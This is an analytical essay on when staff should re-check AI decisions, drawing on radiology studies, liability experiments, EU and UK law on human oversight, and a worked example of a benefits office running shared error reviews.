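*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports a survey of 65 radiologists at an American practice that reads scans remotely, where they had access to a tool that marks possible bleeding inside the skull on head scans. About half (50.8%) said they trusted the tool when it agreed with their interpretation, but only two (3.1%) said they did when it conflicted with their first impression.

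If a radiologist accepts a tool's answer only when it matches her own, the tool can never correct her diagnosis. It may make her more confident, but she still has to read the whole scan. But the survey asked about trust, and a radiologist who doesn't trust a conflicting alert may still look again because of it. About a third (35.4%) agreed that the tool made them less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift. For them, the tool might be worth having even if it saved no time.

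Only seven of the 65 radiologists (10.8%) agreed that the tool had shortened their reading of each scan, while 22 (33.8%) agreed that the extra time they spent on false alarms outweighed the benefits. Twelve of the 23 specialists in imaging the brain and nervous system held this second view, compared with 10 of the 42 other radiologists. The specialists may have less to gain from the tool, although the difference could also be due to chance in such a small survey.

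In written comments, radiologists blamed many false alarms on harmless calcium deposits and flaws in the image. If these are easy to recognise, an alert may take only a few seconds to dismiss. But some radiologists said that false alarms led to more consultations, which also take up a colleague's time. Others reported that the tool's result sometimes arrived after they had begun dictating their findings or too late to be useful. A late result doesn't save the radiologist from reading the scan, and it can make them go back to the scan afterwards.

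The survey used a questionnaire that lacked formal validation, and it did not time anyone's work. It shows that many of these radiologists felt burdened by false alarms, but not how much time they lost.

Gong and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of how AI affected workload or burnout among 2,885 healthcare professionals. They use the term "verification burden" for the mental effort of reviewing AI output and reconciling it with one's own judgement. None of the studies measured this burden directly with a validated tool. We therefore don't know how much of the time AI saves in healthcare goes into double-checking its output.

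Some studies did find that work became slower or more demanding. In a German study, radiologists' reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes when they used software that marks suspicious areas on prostate scans. Their workload ratings did not change significantly, and their diagnostic performance improved. The extra seven minutes might have been worthwhile, depending on how many cancers the radiologists would otherwise have missed. In another study, workload scores among clinicians and nurses in a children's emergency department rose from 43 to 57 on a 100-point scale after they began receiving AI warnings of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Gong and colleagues suggest that verifying the alerts contributed, but constant interruptions could have had the same effect.

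The results were better for AI that drafts notes from a doctor's conversation with a patient. In a randomised trial of 238 physicians, two such products both reduced self-reported workload, but only one significantly reduced the time spent on notes, by 9.5%. A doctor who has just spoken to the patient can check the draft from memory, which may be less tiring than writing the note, even if it takes as long. A radiologist checking an AI's reading of a scan, however, may have to read the scan herself. Checking is more likely to duplicate work when it requires the same steps as the original task.

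Staff expect similar problems with systems that act more independently. Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, interviewed 25 German doctors and nurses about AI that could carry out several administrative steps by itself, such as arranging referrals and follow-up appointments. One nurse predicted, "The work doesn't really go away. It just shifts." These were mostly expectations about future systems, so they are weak evidence of how much checking such systems will require. But they suggest that some staff would check a system's work before they had seen it make a mistake.

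### Why a second look may add little

The example of the invented office has assumed that re-checks catch four in five errors. A real check may catch far fewer, depending partly on what the checker knows and when. If re-checks caught only two in five errors, the threshold for checking would double to 3.75%. Checking the claims with irregular income would still gain £580 a week, but checking everything would lose £1,400.

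A check may catch less when the checker has already seen the system's answer. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* describes an experiment in which radiologists examined chest X-rays with or without AI predictions and the patient's clinical history. Without the AI, the history brought their judgements closer to those of a fully informed benchmark, especially in cases where it had most to add. When the radiologists also saw the AI's prediction, this pattern reversed. The AI lacks this history, so the result is a serious problem for anyone relying on staff to supply what the AI has missed. It also gives organisations a reason to have staff record an opinion before they see the system's answer, at least where context matters.

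A check may also use the same faulty information as the system. If a claimant's income is wrong in the database, the officer can repeat the calculation correctly and get the same wrong payment. The matching results might reassure her, even though a payslip would have shown that both were wrong. The Allegheny call screeners could notice some faulty scores partly because they had heard the call and could open the original records.

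People tend to give this kind of agreement too much weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that gave professional radiologists AI predictions, additional patient information, or both. The additional information improved the radiologists' performance, but on average the AI predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as statistically independent of their own information, when the two could overlap.

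An example shows why the overlap matters. Suppose one in ten patients with certain symptoms has pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray that multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9, a 31% chance of pneumonia. The AI then flags the same X-ray, and its flag would also multiply the odds by four if it were the only evidence. If the two findings were independent, the odds would rise to 16 to 9, a 64% chance. But if the AI was responding only to the shadow the radiologist had already seen, its flag adds nothing and the chance stays at 31%. In practice, the chance will often be somewhere between these two figures.

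Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, most cases should go to either a person or the AI alone, and rarely to a person with AI assistance. This is a strong argument against having staff routinely redo cases with the AI's answer in front of them. The argument is weaker where staff can learn to combine the AI's answer with their own assessment properly, or where the law requires a person to decide.

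In the invented office, this arrangement would suit the regular claims, which the software could decide alone. Claims with irregular income are harder to assign, because many mistakes would remain whether officers decided them (15 errors) or the software did (11). If an officer re-checked the software's decisions and caught four in five of its errors, only about two would remain. A person and a system can therefore do better together than either would alone, provided the person's check adds new information, such as a payslip.

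Checks also become less effective if each checker expects someone else to catch the error. Psychologists use the term "social loafing" for the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. Suppose the office has two officers re-check every claim with irregular income, one after the other. If each caught four in five of the errors that reached them, together they would catch 96%. If each relaxed because of the other and caught only three in five, together they would catch 84%, compared with 80% for one careful officer. The second officer would then cost another £300 a week and prevent only about £88 of additional losses.

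Staff can rely on a system in the same way, by assuming that it would have raised an alarm if anything were wrong. In the teleradiology survey, only four of the 65 radiologists (6.2%) said they examined a scan less thoroughly after the tool found no bleeding. The true number could be higher, because some may not notice themselves doing this or may not want to admit it.

### When staff check too little

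Other workers rarely check AI answers at all. TechRadar's *This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem* reports a survey of 2,000 UK workers by the research company Censuswide for O'Reilly, a learning company. Only 24% said they verified an AI-generated answer before acting on it, and 39% had acted on an answer that turned out to be inaccurate or unsuitable. The survey also found that 35% had received no training or guidance on AI. O'Reilly recommends that employers invest in training, in which it has a commercial interest.

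How much workers should check depends on the task, so the 24% figure alone doesn't establish that they check too little. Someone who asks a chatbot for a more polite way to word an email may have no reason to verify the answer, while someone who asks it about a customer's legal rights probably does. A worker who had acted on one bad answer in a hundred would count towards the 39%, so that figure is not the share of answers that were wrong. But it suggests that many workers accept answers they would have been better off checking.

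These workers may differ from the claims officer because she knows how to calculate a payment by hand and can easily go back to doing so when she doubts the software. People often ask a chatbot about something they don't know how to work out themselves, and checking the answer might mean finding an expert or learning the subject. The same person could therefore redo the work of reliable office software but accept a doubtful answer from a chatbot.

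Staff may also check less as they get used to a system. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI for detecting pulmonary embolisms. The radiologists at first rejected 30% of the cases in which the AI reported a clot, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when the AI was right, or become less willing to question it. Comparing the AI's error rates on the findings they rejected and accepted would help show which.

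The fall in rejections does not show that the radiologists duplicated less work, either, since they could have read every scan in full before agreeing with the AI. Each radiologist read nearly twice as many scans per month by the end, but the total number of scans rose by only 16%. If both figures cover the same scans and period, far fewer radiologists must have been reading these scans each month by then. Each may have read more because the hospitals concentrated the work among fewer people, rather than because they were working faster.

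Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also found that some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them. If they were reading similar scans with similar skill, some must have been rejecting too many correct findings or accepting too many false ones.

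## Responsibility as a reason to check

A claims officer may believe the software is right about nearly every routine claim and still recalculate each one, because she has to sign the decision. The Austrian physician who trusted AI but double-checked its suggestions may have done so for the same reason. Jovanović, Vukićević and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia*, found similarly mixed views in focus groups with 16 radiologists. The radiologists thought AI could save time and reduce human error, but they all agreed that it could only assist people, under human guidance and supervision. They may have doubted the software, or thought a doctor should decide however good the software was.

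### Distrust, blame and duty

An officer who recalculates every claim may distrust the software, fear that others will blame her for its mistakes, or believe she has a duty to judge each claim herself. Her manager sees the same behaviour in each case, but what would end it depends on her reason.

| Why she recalculates | What would let her stop | What accuracy figures would do |
|---|---|---|
| She distrusts the software | Evidence of how often it is right on the claims she handles | Possibly change her mind |
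| She fears blame | A credible promise that nobody will penalise her for an error she had no reason to suspect | Tell her what she already believes |
| She thinks she must judge each claim | A decision that the software may decide, or an agreement on what judging a claim involves | Leave her duty as it was |

An officer can re-check claims for fear of blame without being wrong about anything. Re-checking a regular claim in the invented office costs £3 and prevents an average loss of £1.60, so it doesn't pay by the checking rule. But suppose taking the blame for an uncaught error would be as bad for her as losing £400. Re-checking then spares her £3.20 worth of blame on average, and the office pays the £3. More evidence that the software is wrong on only 1% of these claims wouldn't change her calculation, which already uses that figure.

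A staff member can also have more than one reason to check. If the office removes her doubts about the software but still disciplines staff for errors in decisions they signed, she may go on checking as before.

### Managers who penalise overrides

Fear of blame can also lead staff to accept a system's advice when they know better. Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam, of the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management and ESMT Berlin, studied this in a laboratory experiment, described in ResponseSource's press release *Workers are punished for ignoring AI advice*. Decision-makers received an AI recommendation and chose whether to follow it or use their own judgement. Managers then paid them a bonus. Some managers could see all the recommendations, and others saw only one or none.

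Managers paid lower bonuses to decision-makers who departed from an AI's advice, even when this led to a better result. They were especially likely to do so when the decision turned out badly, according to *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions*, a blog post about the research.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *Delegating Decisions and Blame to Humans and Machines*, the abstract of a talk by Kremer, appears to describe the same experiment. It reports that managers blamed decision-makers for overriding the algorithm even though they knew that overrides tended to serve the managers' interests. The decision-makers responded by making too little use of what they knew.

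The press release claims that decisions got worse under AI, but the abstract supports only the weaker claim that organisations gain less from AI than they could. The press release also gives no figures for the size of the effect, so it is hard to judge how much it would matter in a real office.

Penalties for overriding the software may not reduce duplicated work. An officer could still recalculate a claim, find that the software was wrong and approve its answer anyway to avoid an argument with her manager, leaving the error in place after the work had been done twice.

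McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a similar problem, in which a recommendation can change what a decision-maker wants as well as what she believes. If she hopes to avoid an audit, for instance, she follows the recommendation more closely than the information in it justifies. As a possible remedy, they suggest an algorithm that withholds some recommendations. In the invented office, the software could withhold its recommendation on claims with irregular income, where it is often wrong, so that nobody could blame an officer for departing from it.

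### How jurors judge radiologists

Doctors also have to consider how a court would judge them. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to imagine that a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50.0% of participants held the radiologist liable, compared with 72.9% when the AI had flagged it. For the cancer, the figures were 63.5% and 78.7%. These figures come from *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by AZmed, which sells AI for radiology.

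Based on these results, half of the jurors may blame the radiologist for the missed bleed if she accepts a wrong all-clear, and nearly three-quarters may blame her if she overrules a correct alarm. She cannot protect herself by always agreeing with the AI, and no jury will see the many times she rightly dismisses a false alarm. McCombs School of Business' *Who's to Blame When AI Makes a Medical Error?* reports researchers' warning that medical liability could place an unrealistic expectation on doctors to know when to override AI and when to trust it.

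Participants were more lenient when they knew the AI's error rates. When they learned that half of its alarms were false, the share who held the radiologist liable for overruling its alarm about the bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) adds that when both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, the share fell from half to a third once participants knew how often the AI's all-clears were wrong. Accuracy figures can therefore ease the fear of blame, but only if the people who would assign blame see them too.

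Jurors may also be less likely to hold a doctor liable if she does the work twice. In a follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan only after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that the double reading made participants less likely to hold the radiologist liable. So a radiologist who trusts the AI completely could still have a reason to read every scan herself.

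AJMC (2026) notes that the experiment cannot predict the outcome of real cases, and that double reading might not help when the AI misses the abnormality too. But an earlier experiment, in which a doctor had to choose a dose of chemotherapy, also found that jurors favour doctors who accept AI advice. *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* reports that the American adults who took part did so even when the dose harmed the patient. One of the researchers, Alexander Stremitzer, cautioned that real verdicts also depend on expert witnesses and on how jurors influence each other.

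Lawmakers could reduce the pressure on staff by making the AI's manufacturer pay for some of the harm. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models how to divide liability between a user and a manufacturer that chooses how accurate to make its AI. Sharing liability would help a doctor who fears a lawsuit more than it would help a claims officer who fears losing her job.

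### What the law requires of the human

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. Article 14 requires the companies that supply these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

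Neither article generally requires staff to redo the system's work. Awareness of automation bias is not enough to prevent it, since a caseworker may know about the bias and still have no time to look for errors. The duties in these articles do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers listed uses such as benefit decisions, and the later one covers AI built into products already subject to EU safety law.

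Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825m after finding that it had broken the law by automatically suspending drivers who had low ratings or were suspected of fraud (Mills & Reeve, *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making*, 2026). Uber has appealed.

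The UK now has more permissive rules. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, explains that since 5 February 2026 organisations have generally been free to make such decisions if they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits apply to sensitive information such as health data.

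In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, a draft published on 31 March 2026, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, explains what it considers meaningful human involvement. A person should review every decision before it takes effect, consider the relevant data and have the authority to change the decision. They should also have enough training to understand the system's logic and limitations. The organisation should keep a record of how they were involved.

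An officer could meet these criteria by reading the facts of a claim and checking whether the software's answer fits them, without repeating its calculation. Repeating the calculation would not meet them if the officer had no power to change the payment. If staff recalculate claims out of duty, agreeing with them on what a proper review includes may therefore help.

Employers can also undermine meaningful involvement by punishing overrides. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises earlier advice that reviewers should be confident they will not suffer for overriding a system. The ICO also warned that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may legally count as solely automated. Reviewers will agree with an accurate system most of the time, so they need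 some record of their assessment. A short note of the facts they considered could be enough, and would take less work than a second calculation.

The ICO's position could still change. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (13 November 2026) describes the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code will follow, and in *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026), Arnold & Porter expects that courts will have to take it into account.

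### Two hundred signatures a day

Suppose a caseworker must sign 200 benefit decisions a day. In a seven-and-a-half-hour day, she has just over two minutes for each, but a proper review takes six, so she can review only 75. If the claims resemble those in the invented office, the 200 decisions contain about four errors, and she catches four in five of the errors in the claims she reviews.

Signing all 200 unread is the worst option. It catches no errors, and each signature falsely implies that someone has considered the claim. Claimants may also miss out on the safeguards that UK law requires for automated decisions if the office mistakes theirs for human ones.

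She could instead review 75 claims and sign all 200. If she chose the 75 at random, she would catch about 1.2 of the four errors. If she reviewed all 20 claims with irregular income and 55 others, she would catch about 2.2. This is much better for claimants than signing blindly, but nobody would have considered the other 125 decisions. The ICO's draft rejects ad hoc spot-checking for this reason. Skipping only the claims the software approves would not solve the problem either, because the draft counts approving a benefit, like refusing one, as a significant decision.

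The law is looser for the intelligence services. For them, the 2025 Act treats a decision as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. If an analyst could have opened a file but did not, that opportunity might be enough to keep the decision from counting as entirely automated, but it would not be enough under the test that applies to the benefits caseworker.

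She best meets her duty by refusing to sign claims she has not read. She would review the 75 claims most likely to contain errors, sign those she agreed with, and return the other 125 unsigned with a written explanation. But claimants might then wait for money they need, so the office must quickly decide how to handle the unsigned claims. It could hire more staff or redesign the screen so that a caseworker can properly consider a simple claim in two minutes. It could also openly let the software decide some claims, with the safeguards in place. To do that, an office in the EU would need one of the exceptions in Article 22. In the UK, automating decisions about a disability benefit that depends on health data would generally require explicit consent, or legal authority together with a substantial public interest.

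A caseworker who refuses may risk her job, which is a good reason to hold the organisation responsible for giving her enough time. Spatola, in *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop*, argues that staff must be able to override in practice as well as on paper.

### When to keep checking everything

Staff should keep full checks where an error would be grave enough. Suppose that wrongly removing a child from home does harm equivalent to £1 million, and that a full check costs £300 and catches four in five errors. The check is worthwhile if the system is wrong more often than about once in 2,700 cases. A small agency may take years to handle that many cases, so it could have an excellent record and still not know whether errors are rare enough to stop checking.

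It also matters whether the organisation can reverse the decision. An office can pay arrears to a claimant it wrongly refused, although she may have lost her home in the meantime, but a hospital cannot restore an organ it removed unnecessarily. The right to contest a decision gives little protection if the harm is permanent by the time anyone hears the complaint.

The AI Act requires a full check in one such area. Under Article 14, an organisation that uses AI to identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

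For serious decisions, staff should ideally form their own judgment before seeing the system's answer, but waiting can be dangerous. If a system flags possible sepsis in a patient, staff may need to start treatment first and finish the check afterwards.

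## Reviewing error cases together

Staff can safely stop checking everything only if they know which cases the system tends to get wrong. An officer working alone in the invented claims office finds too few errors to see a pattern. In a shared error review, staff meet regularly to examine cases that the system or the staff got wrong, and agree what to do differently. The review is meant to replace a general impression that the system gets things wrong with knowledge of which cases go wrong, how often and why.

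Explaining why an automated aid makes errors can greatly affect how much people trust and rely on it. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, used the soldier-detection task in three studies. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first. Once they had seen it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation raised their trust and reliance, even when the aid did not deserve the trust.

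A meeting that only showed errors could therefore turn staff against a good system, and one that only explained errors could reconcile them to a bad one. Knowing why an aid might err doesn't tell anyone how often it does. A review has to count the errors as well as explain them, and a session might go like this:

1. Draw cases the system got wrong, cases staff got wrong and a random sample of cases on which they agreed.
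2. Establish the right answer to each case without showing who decided what.
3. State how many cases each group of errors came from.
4. Sort the errors by cause.
5. Agree which cases to accept and which to check.
6. Send faults to whoever maintains the system.
7. Report at the next meeting on what has changed.

Researchers have studied several of these steps separately, mostly with students, online workers or radiologists. None of the studies discussed below tested the whole procedure on staff who work with an AI system every day, so the case for combining the steps is inferred from evidence about individual steps.

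### Choosing the cases

Suppose the twenty officers in the invented office re-check every claim for four weeks, this time recording the kind of claim and whether their answer matched the software's. They disagree with the software on 84 of the 4,000 claims. Nobody yet knows whether the officer or the software was right on any of them. The office selects all 84 for review and adds 60 of the 3,916 claims on which the officer and the software agreed, choosing 30 at random from each kind of claim.

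Reviewing claims on which the officer and the software agreed may reveal errors that both made, which a list of disagreements would not include. It also lets staff see some of the software's successes. Otherwise, the officers would spend the whole meeting on disputed claims, although the software is right 98% of the time.

*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) reports an experiment that suggests what can happen when errors get more attention than successes. In it, 234 online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. They judged ten reviews with AI advice, then eight more, then another ten. For most participants, the middle eight were a "debugging" exercise, in which they looked for mistakes in the AI's advice and in the words it highlighted as its reasons, and then learned what they had missed. The researchers hoped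 this would teach them when to rely on the AI.

Participants made worse use of the AI's advice after the exercise. Those who began with a wrong answer switched to the AI's correct one 30% of the time, down from 38% before. Participants also became slightly worse at keeping a right answer when the AI was wrong (64% before and 61% after), so they had not become more discerning. Their accuracy fell from 67% to 63%.

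The AI was right on eight of the ten reviews in each main set, but on only four of the eight in the exercise. The exercise therefore made the AI look much less accurate than it was, and participants had already underrated it. But the exercise may not have caused the whole decline. A control group judged the same eight reviews without feedback, and He and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how their reliance changed. The study took 51 minutes on average, so some participants may just have been tired.

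The order of the cases might matter too. Switching fell particularly far, from 43% to 29%, among participants who saw the AI at its worst first, although the differences between orders were not statistically significant. *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* (2006), a dissertation, found that people trusted an aid less when its errors were more recent. These are reasons not to begin or end a meeting with the errors, so a chair might as well mix them in at random.

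Strong reactions to a single error can still be sensible. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams that included AIs. On some questions, an AI could answer by itself, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. One AI confidently answered "Willy Wonka" to a question about Christ, which prompted an immediate request to mute that AI for the rest of the game.

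The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on. Nearly three-quarters of the decisions to mute came later than was ideal. Teams that distrusted an AI's judgement about when to answer could mute it and still consider its suggestions on questions that the players answered together.

### Shame and blame

Staff may be reluctant to attend a meeting about errors when some of the errors are theirs. *Does learning from mistakes have to be painful?* (Koo and Smith, 2019) describes this problem in the radiology department at Leeds Teaching Hospitals. Before November 2011, fewer than a dozen radiologists came to its meetings about reporting errors. They discussed about 20 cases a year in an atmosphere of blame and guilt, and similar mistakes kept coming up.

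The department then relaunched the meetings. It removed the names of patients and staff from the error cases, cancelled routine sessions so that people could attend, counted attendance towards appraisals and served a good lunch. It also separated the meetings from staff discipline. A formal investigation could refer a case to the meetings for teaching, but the hospital could not use the discussions in an investigation.

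Over the next five years, average meeting attendance was 27 to 31 of the department's 60 or so consultants. The share who submitted at least one case a year rose from 45% to 72%. The department made many changes together, so we can't tell which one made the difference, though the lunch may have helped.

Radiologists could also submit "good spots", where someone had noticed a subtle finding that others might have missed. The department named these people and gave them a token such as a bottle of beer. Good spots often taught the same lesson as an error, but without embarrassing anyone. If an organisation copied this idea for an AI system and praised only staff who caught the AI's mistakes, it would encourage them to override the AI. It should also praise staff who began with the wrong answer and accepted the AI's correction.

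Even with these protections, only about a quarter of consultants submitted an error of their own in any year, and this share did not change significantly. A meeting that relies on staff to report their own errors will probably miss most of them. The invented office can find errors in its records instead, but officers may see this as surveillance, so it needs to keep the review separate from discipline at least as firmly. In a small team, colleagues may recognise a case even without a name on it, so a manager cannot guarantee complete anonymity.

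### Settling the right answer

To work out who was right about the 84 disputed claims, the office asks an experienced officer from another team, who decided none of them, to adjudicate. She works from payslips and other original documents. For each claim she sees two answers, in random order, without knowing which came from the software. She finds that the software was wrong on 64 claims and the original officer on 20.

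If the office had skipped this step and counted every disagreement as a software error, it would have blamed the software for 20 mistakes that officers made. In practice, the miscount could be much larger. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024) used commercial AI to compare 25,104 chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals with the radiologists' signed reports. The AI found a discrepancy in 5,289 cases. A radiologist employed by the AI's supplier judged that 47 of them contained a missed finding that mattered to the patient, and the hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 of those.

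Only about one disagreement in 150 exposed an important omission by a radiologist. Many of the others were false alarms or findings that didn't matter clinically. Some arose because a report might say "known extensive disease" without listing each abnormality the AI had detected.

The Dutch review is a poor model for adjudication in other ways. The supplier's radiologist could see what the AI had marked and spent an average of about three seconds on each case. That may be enough to dismiss an obvious false alarm, but a reader working that quickly could also dismiss a real finding. The study looked only for abnormalities that the AI had detected and the report had left out, so it did not measure how often the AI missed something a radiologist had reported, or how often both missed the same thing.

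Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025) used a more careful method in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*. Two consultants agreed on the right answer for 336 X-ray images of children with brittle bones. The consultants knew why each child had been X-rayed and could look at earlier images where these existed. Seven other radiologists then read the images without this information, first alone and later with an AI tool. The researchers singled out the cases in which at least five of the seven had disagreed with the AI, whichever side was right.

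These results are a reason not to use a review to decide who is better overall. The average radiologist was right on 83.4% of examinations without the AI and 90.7% with it, even though the AI alone was right on only 74.8%. The improvement came mainly from reporting fewer fractures that were not there. Had the radiologists compared only overall accuracy, they might have concluded that they had nothing to learn from the AI. Some of the improvement could have come from reading the same images twice, although eight weeks passed between the two rounds.

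Even a careful adjudicator can be unfair to the person who made the original decision, because an error often looks obvious to someone who knows how the case turned out. *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation in lung cancer* (Tugwell-Allsup, England and Owen, 2025) reviews cases from a Welsh health board. In one, a radiologist reported a 62-year-old man's chest X-ray as normal. Nearly four years later, a scan found advanced cancer in his right lung. When the AI analysed the original X-ray retrospectively, it marked a suspicious area in the same place. Anyone who sees that mark and knows about the cancer is likely to wonder how the radiologist could have missed it.

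But the researchers chose many of their X-rays because the patients later developed lung cancer. A radiologist doing routine readings doesn't know which patients will develop cancer, and sees many harmless shadows. The adjudicator should therefore decide separately what the right answer was, using everything now known about the case, and whether the person should have found it, using only what was available at the time.

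One way to answer the second question is to give the case to several colleagues, mixed in with ordinary cases, without telling them the outcome. In the brittle-bone study, five of the seven radiologists missed a fracture near a girl's hip that the AI detected. If most specialists miss a fracture, the one on duty was probably not careless. Staff who knew this could spend the meeting on how to find such fractures instead of on who missed one.

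### Counting errors against the cases they came from

Before the meeting, the adjudicator summarises the disputed claims.

| | Irregular income | Regular income |
|---|---|---|
| Claims decided in four weeks | 400 | 3,600 |
| Disagreements | 37 | 47 |
| Software wrong | 35 | 29 |
| Officer wrong | 2 | 18 |
| Software errors found, as a share of claims | 8.8% | 0.8% |

Regular claims produced more disagreements, but those disagreements came from nine times as many claims, and many were the officers' mistakes. Looking only at the number of disagreements would therefore be misleading, because it would make regular claims seem like the bigger problem.

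The table leaves out errors that the officers missed, but reviewing agreed claims can reveal some of them. The adjudicator finds one error among the 30 with irregular income and none among the 30 with regular income. If one in 30 of the 363 agreed claims with irregular income were wrong, there would be about 12 more errors, and the software's error rate for claims with irregular income would rise to nearly 12%. A single error is weak evidence for that figure, but it shows that the officer and the software can agree and both be wrong.

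The Leeds department could not make a table like this because staff chose which cases to submit. Over 30 meetings it collected 632 cases, including 58 missed lung cancers. Melanoma, the chair's specialty, was over-represented, and there were relatively few ultrasound scans. Koo and Smith recognised these biases and suggested using them to plan future meetings. The cases were useful for teaching, but they could not show whether radiologists missed lung cancers more often than other abnormalities, which is the more important question for an organisation deciding what to check.

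### Looking for causes

The adjudicator also sorts the software's 64 known errors by cause.

| Cause of the software's error | Irregular income | Regular income |
|---|---|---|
| It spread the claimant's earnings evenly over the months | 28 | 0 |
| The record contained a wrong or outdated figure | 5 | 17 |
| No cause found | 2 | 12 |
| Total | 35 | 29 |

Most errors on irregular claims have the same cause, and officers can recognise the affected claims before checking them. Errors on regular claims mostly come from bad records, which look correct until somebody compares them with the original documents. The two groups therefore differ both in how often the software is wrong and in how easily staff can target their checks.

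The table has a row for errors without a known cause because people who feel obliged to explain every error will invent explanations. The 20 staff errors also need to be sorted by cause. Thirteen happened because officers used last year's allowance, and the office can prevent this by correcting its guidance.

Tugwell-Allsup and colleagues sorted AI errors in a similar way. An independent consultant reviewed cases in which the AI had reported an abnormality that was not there. Several false alarms came from ordinary shadows, including those of nipples, breasts and shoulder blades, and from blood vessels seen end-on. In another case, the AI mistook the appearance of an underexposed X-ray for fluid and other problems in the lungs.

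Some of these causes lay partly outside the AI. Radiographers control the exposure and normally position a patient so that the shoulder blades do not overlap the lungs. Better images might prevent some false alarms without any change to the software. A radiologist who knows about nipple shadows can check for one when the AI marks a spot where a nipple would appear, instead of doubting all its alarms.

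But a convincing explanation can make staff too forgiving, as it did with the students in Dzindolet's study. A radiologist who has seen several nipple shadows explained might dismiss a real tumour in the same place. The review consists of selected images and gives no error rates for each cause, so she can't use it to judge how likely that is. It also didn't test whether seeing the images changed how radiologists used the AI.

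An explanation deserves more confidence if it correctly predicts errors that nobody used in forming it. If the software fails because it spreads earnings evenly, it should usually be right in months when a claimant earns close to their average, and make its largest errors when their pay is unusually high or low. The office can check this against the next month's claims. If the errors don't follow that pattern, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

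### Discussing the cases as a group

The twenty officers cannot discuss 144 claims in an hour, so the chair selects twelve that illustrate the main results. They include software errors, staff errors and claims that the software got right. The officers read the facts of each claim and write down their own answers before anyone speaks. The chair then reveals what the software decided and what the adjudicator found.

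This precaution matters because a group may follow a system more readily than one person would. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared 93 individuals with 92 groups. Participants read profiles of criminal defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. They could see a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial program that some American states have used for this purpose. Groups discussed each defendant in a chatroom until their members agreed.

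The groups followed COMPAS more often than the individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, and were not significantly more accurate. In the chat logs, some members took the program's prediction as their starting point, and groups that could not agree sometimes used it as a tiebreaker, which may explain why groups followed it more often. An unreliable program is a poor way to settle a dispute, and COMPAS was right on only 57% of the profiles from which the researchers drew the main task.

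In Chiang and colleagues' study, groups whose members differed more in how they judged defendants relied on COMPAS less, but their decisions were no more accurate. The groups needed better information about when COMPAS was right, which an adjudicated review could provide. However, they were making new decisions, so the results may not carry over to a meeting where somebody has already established the answers.

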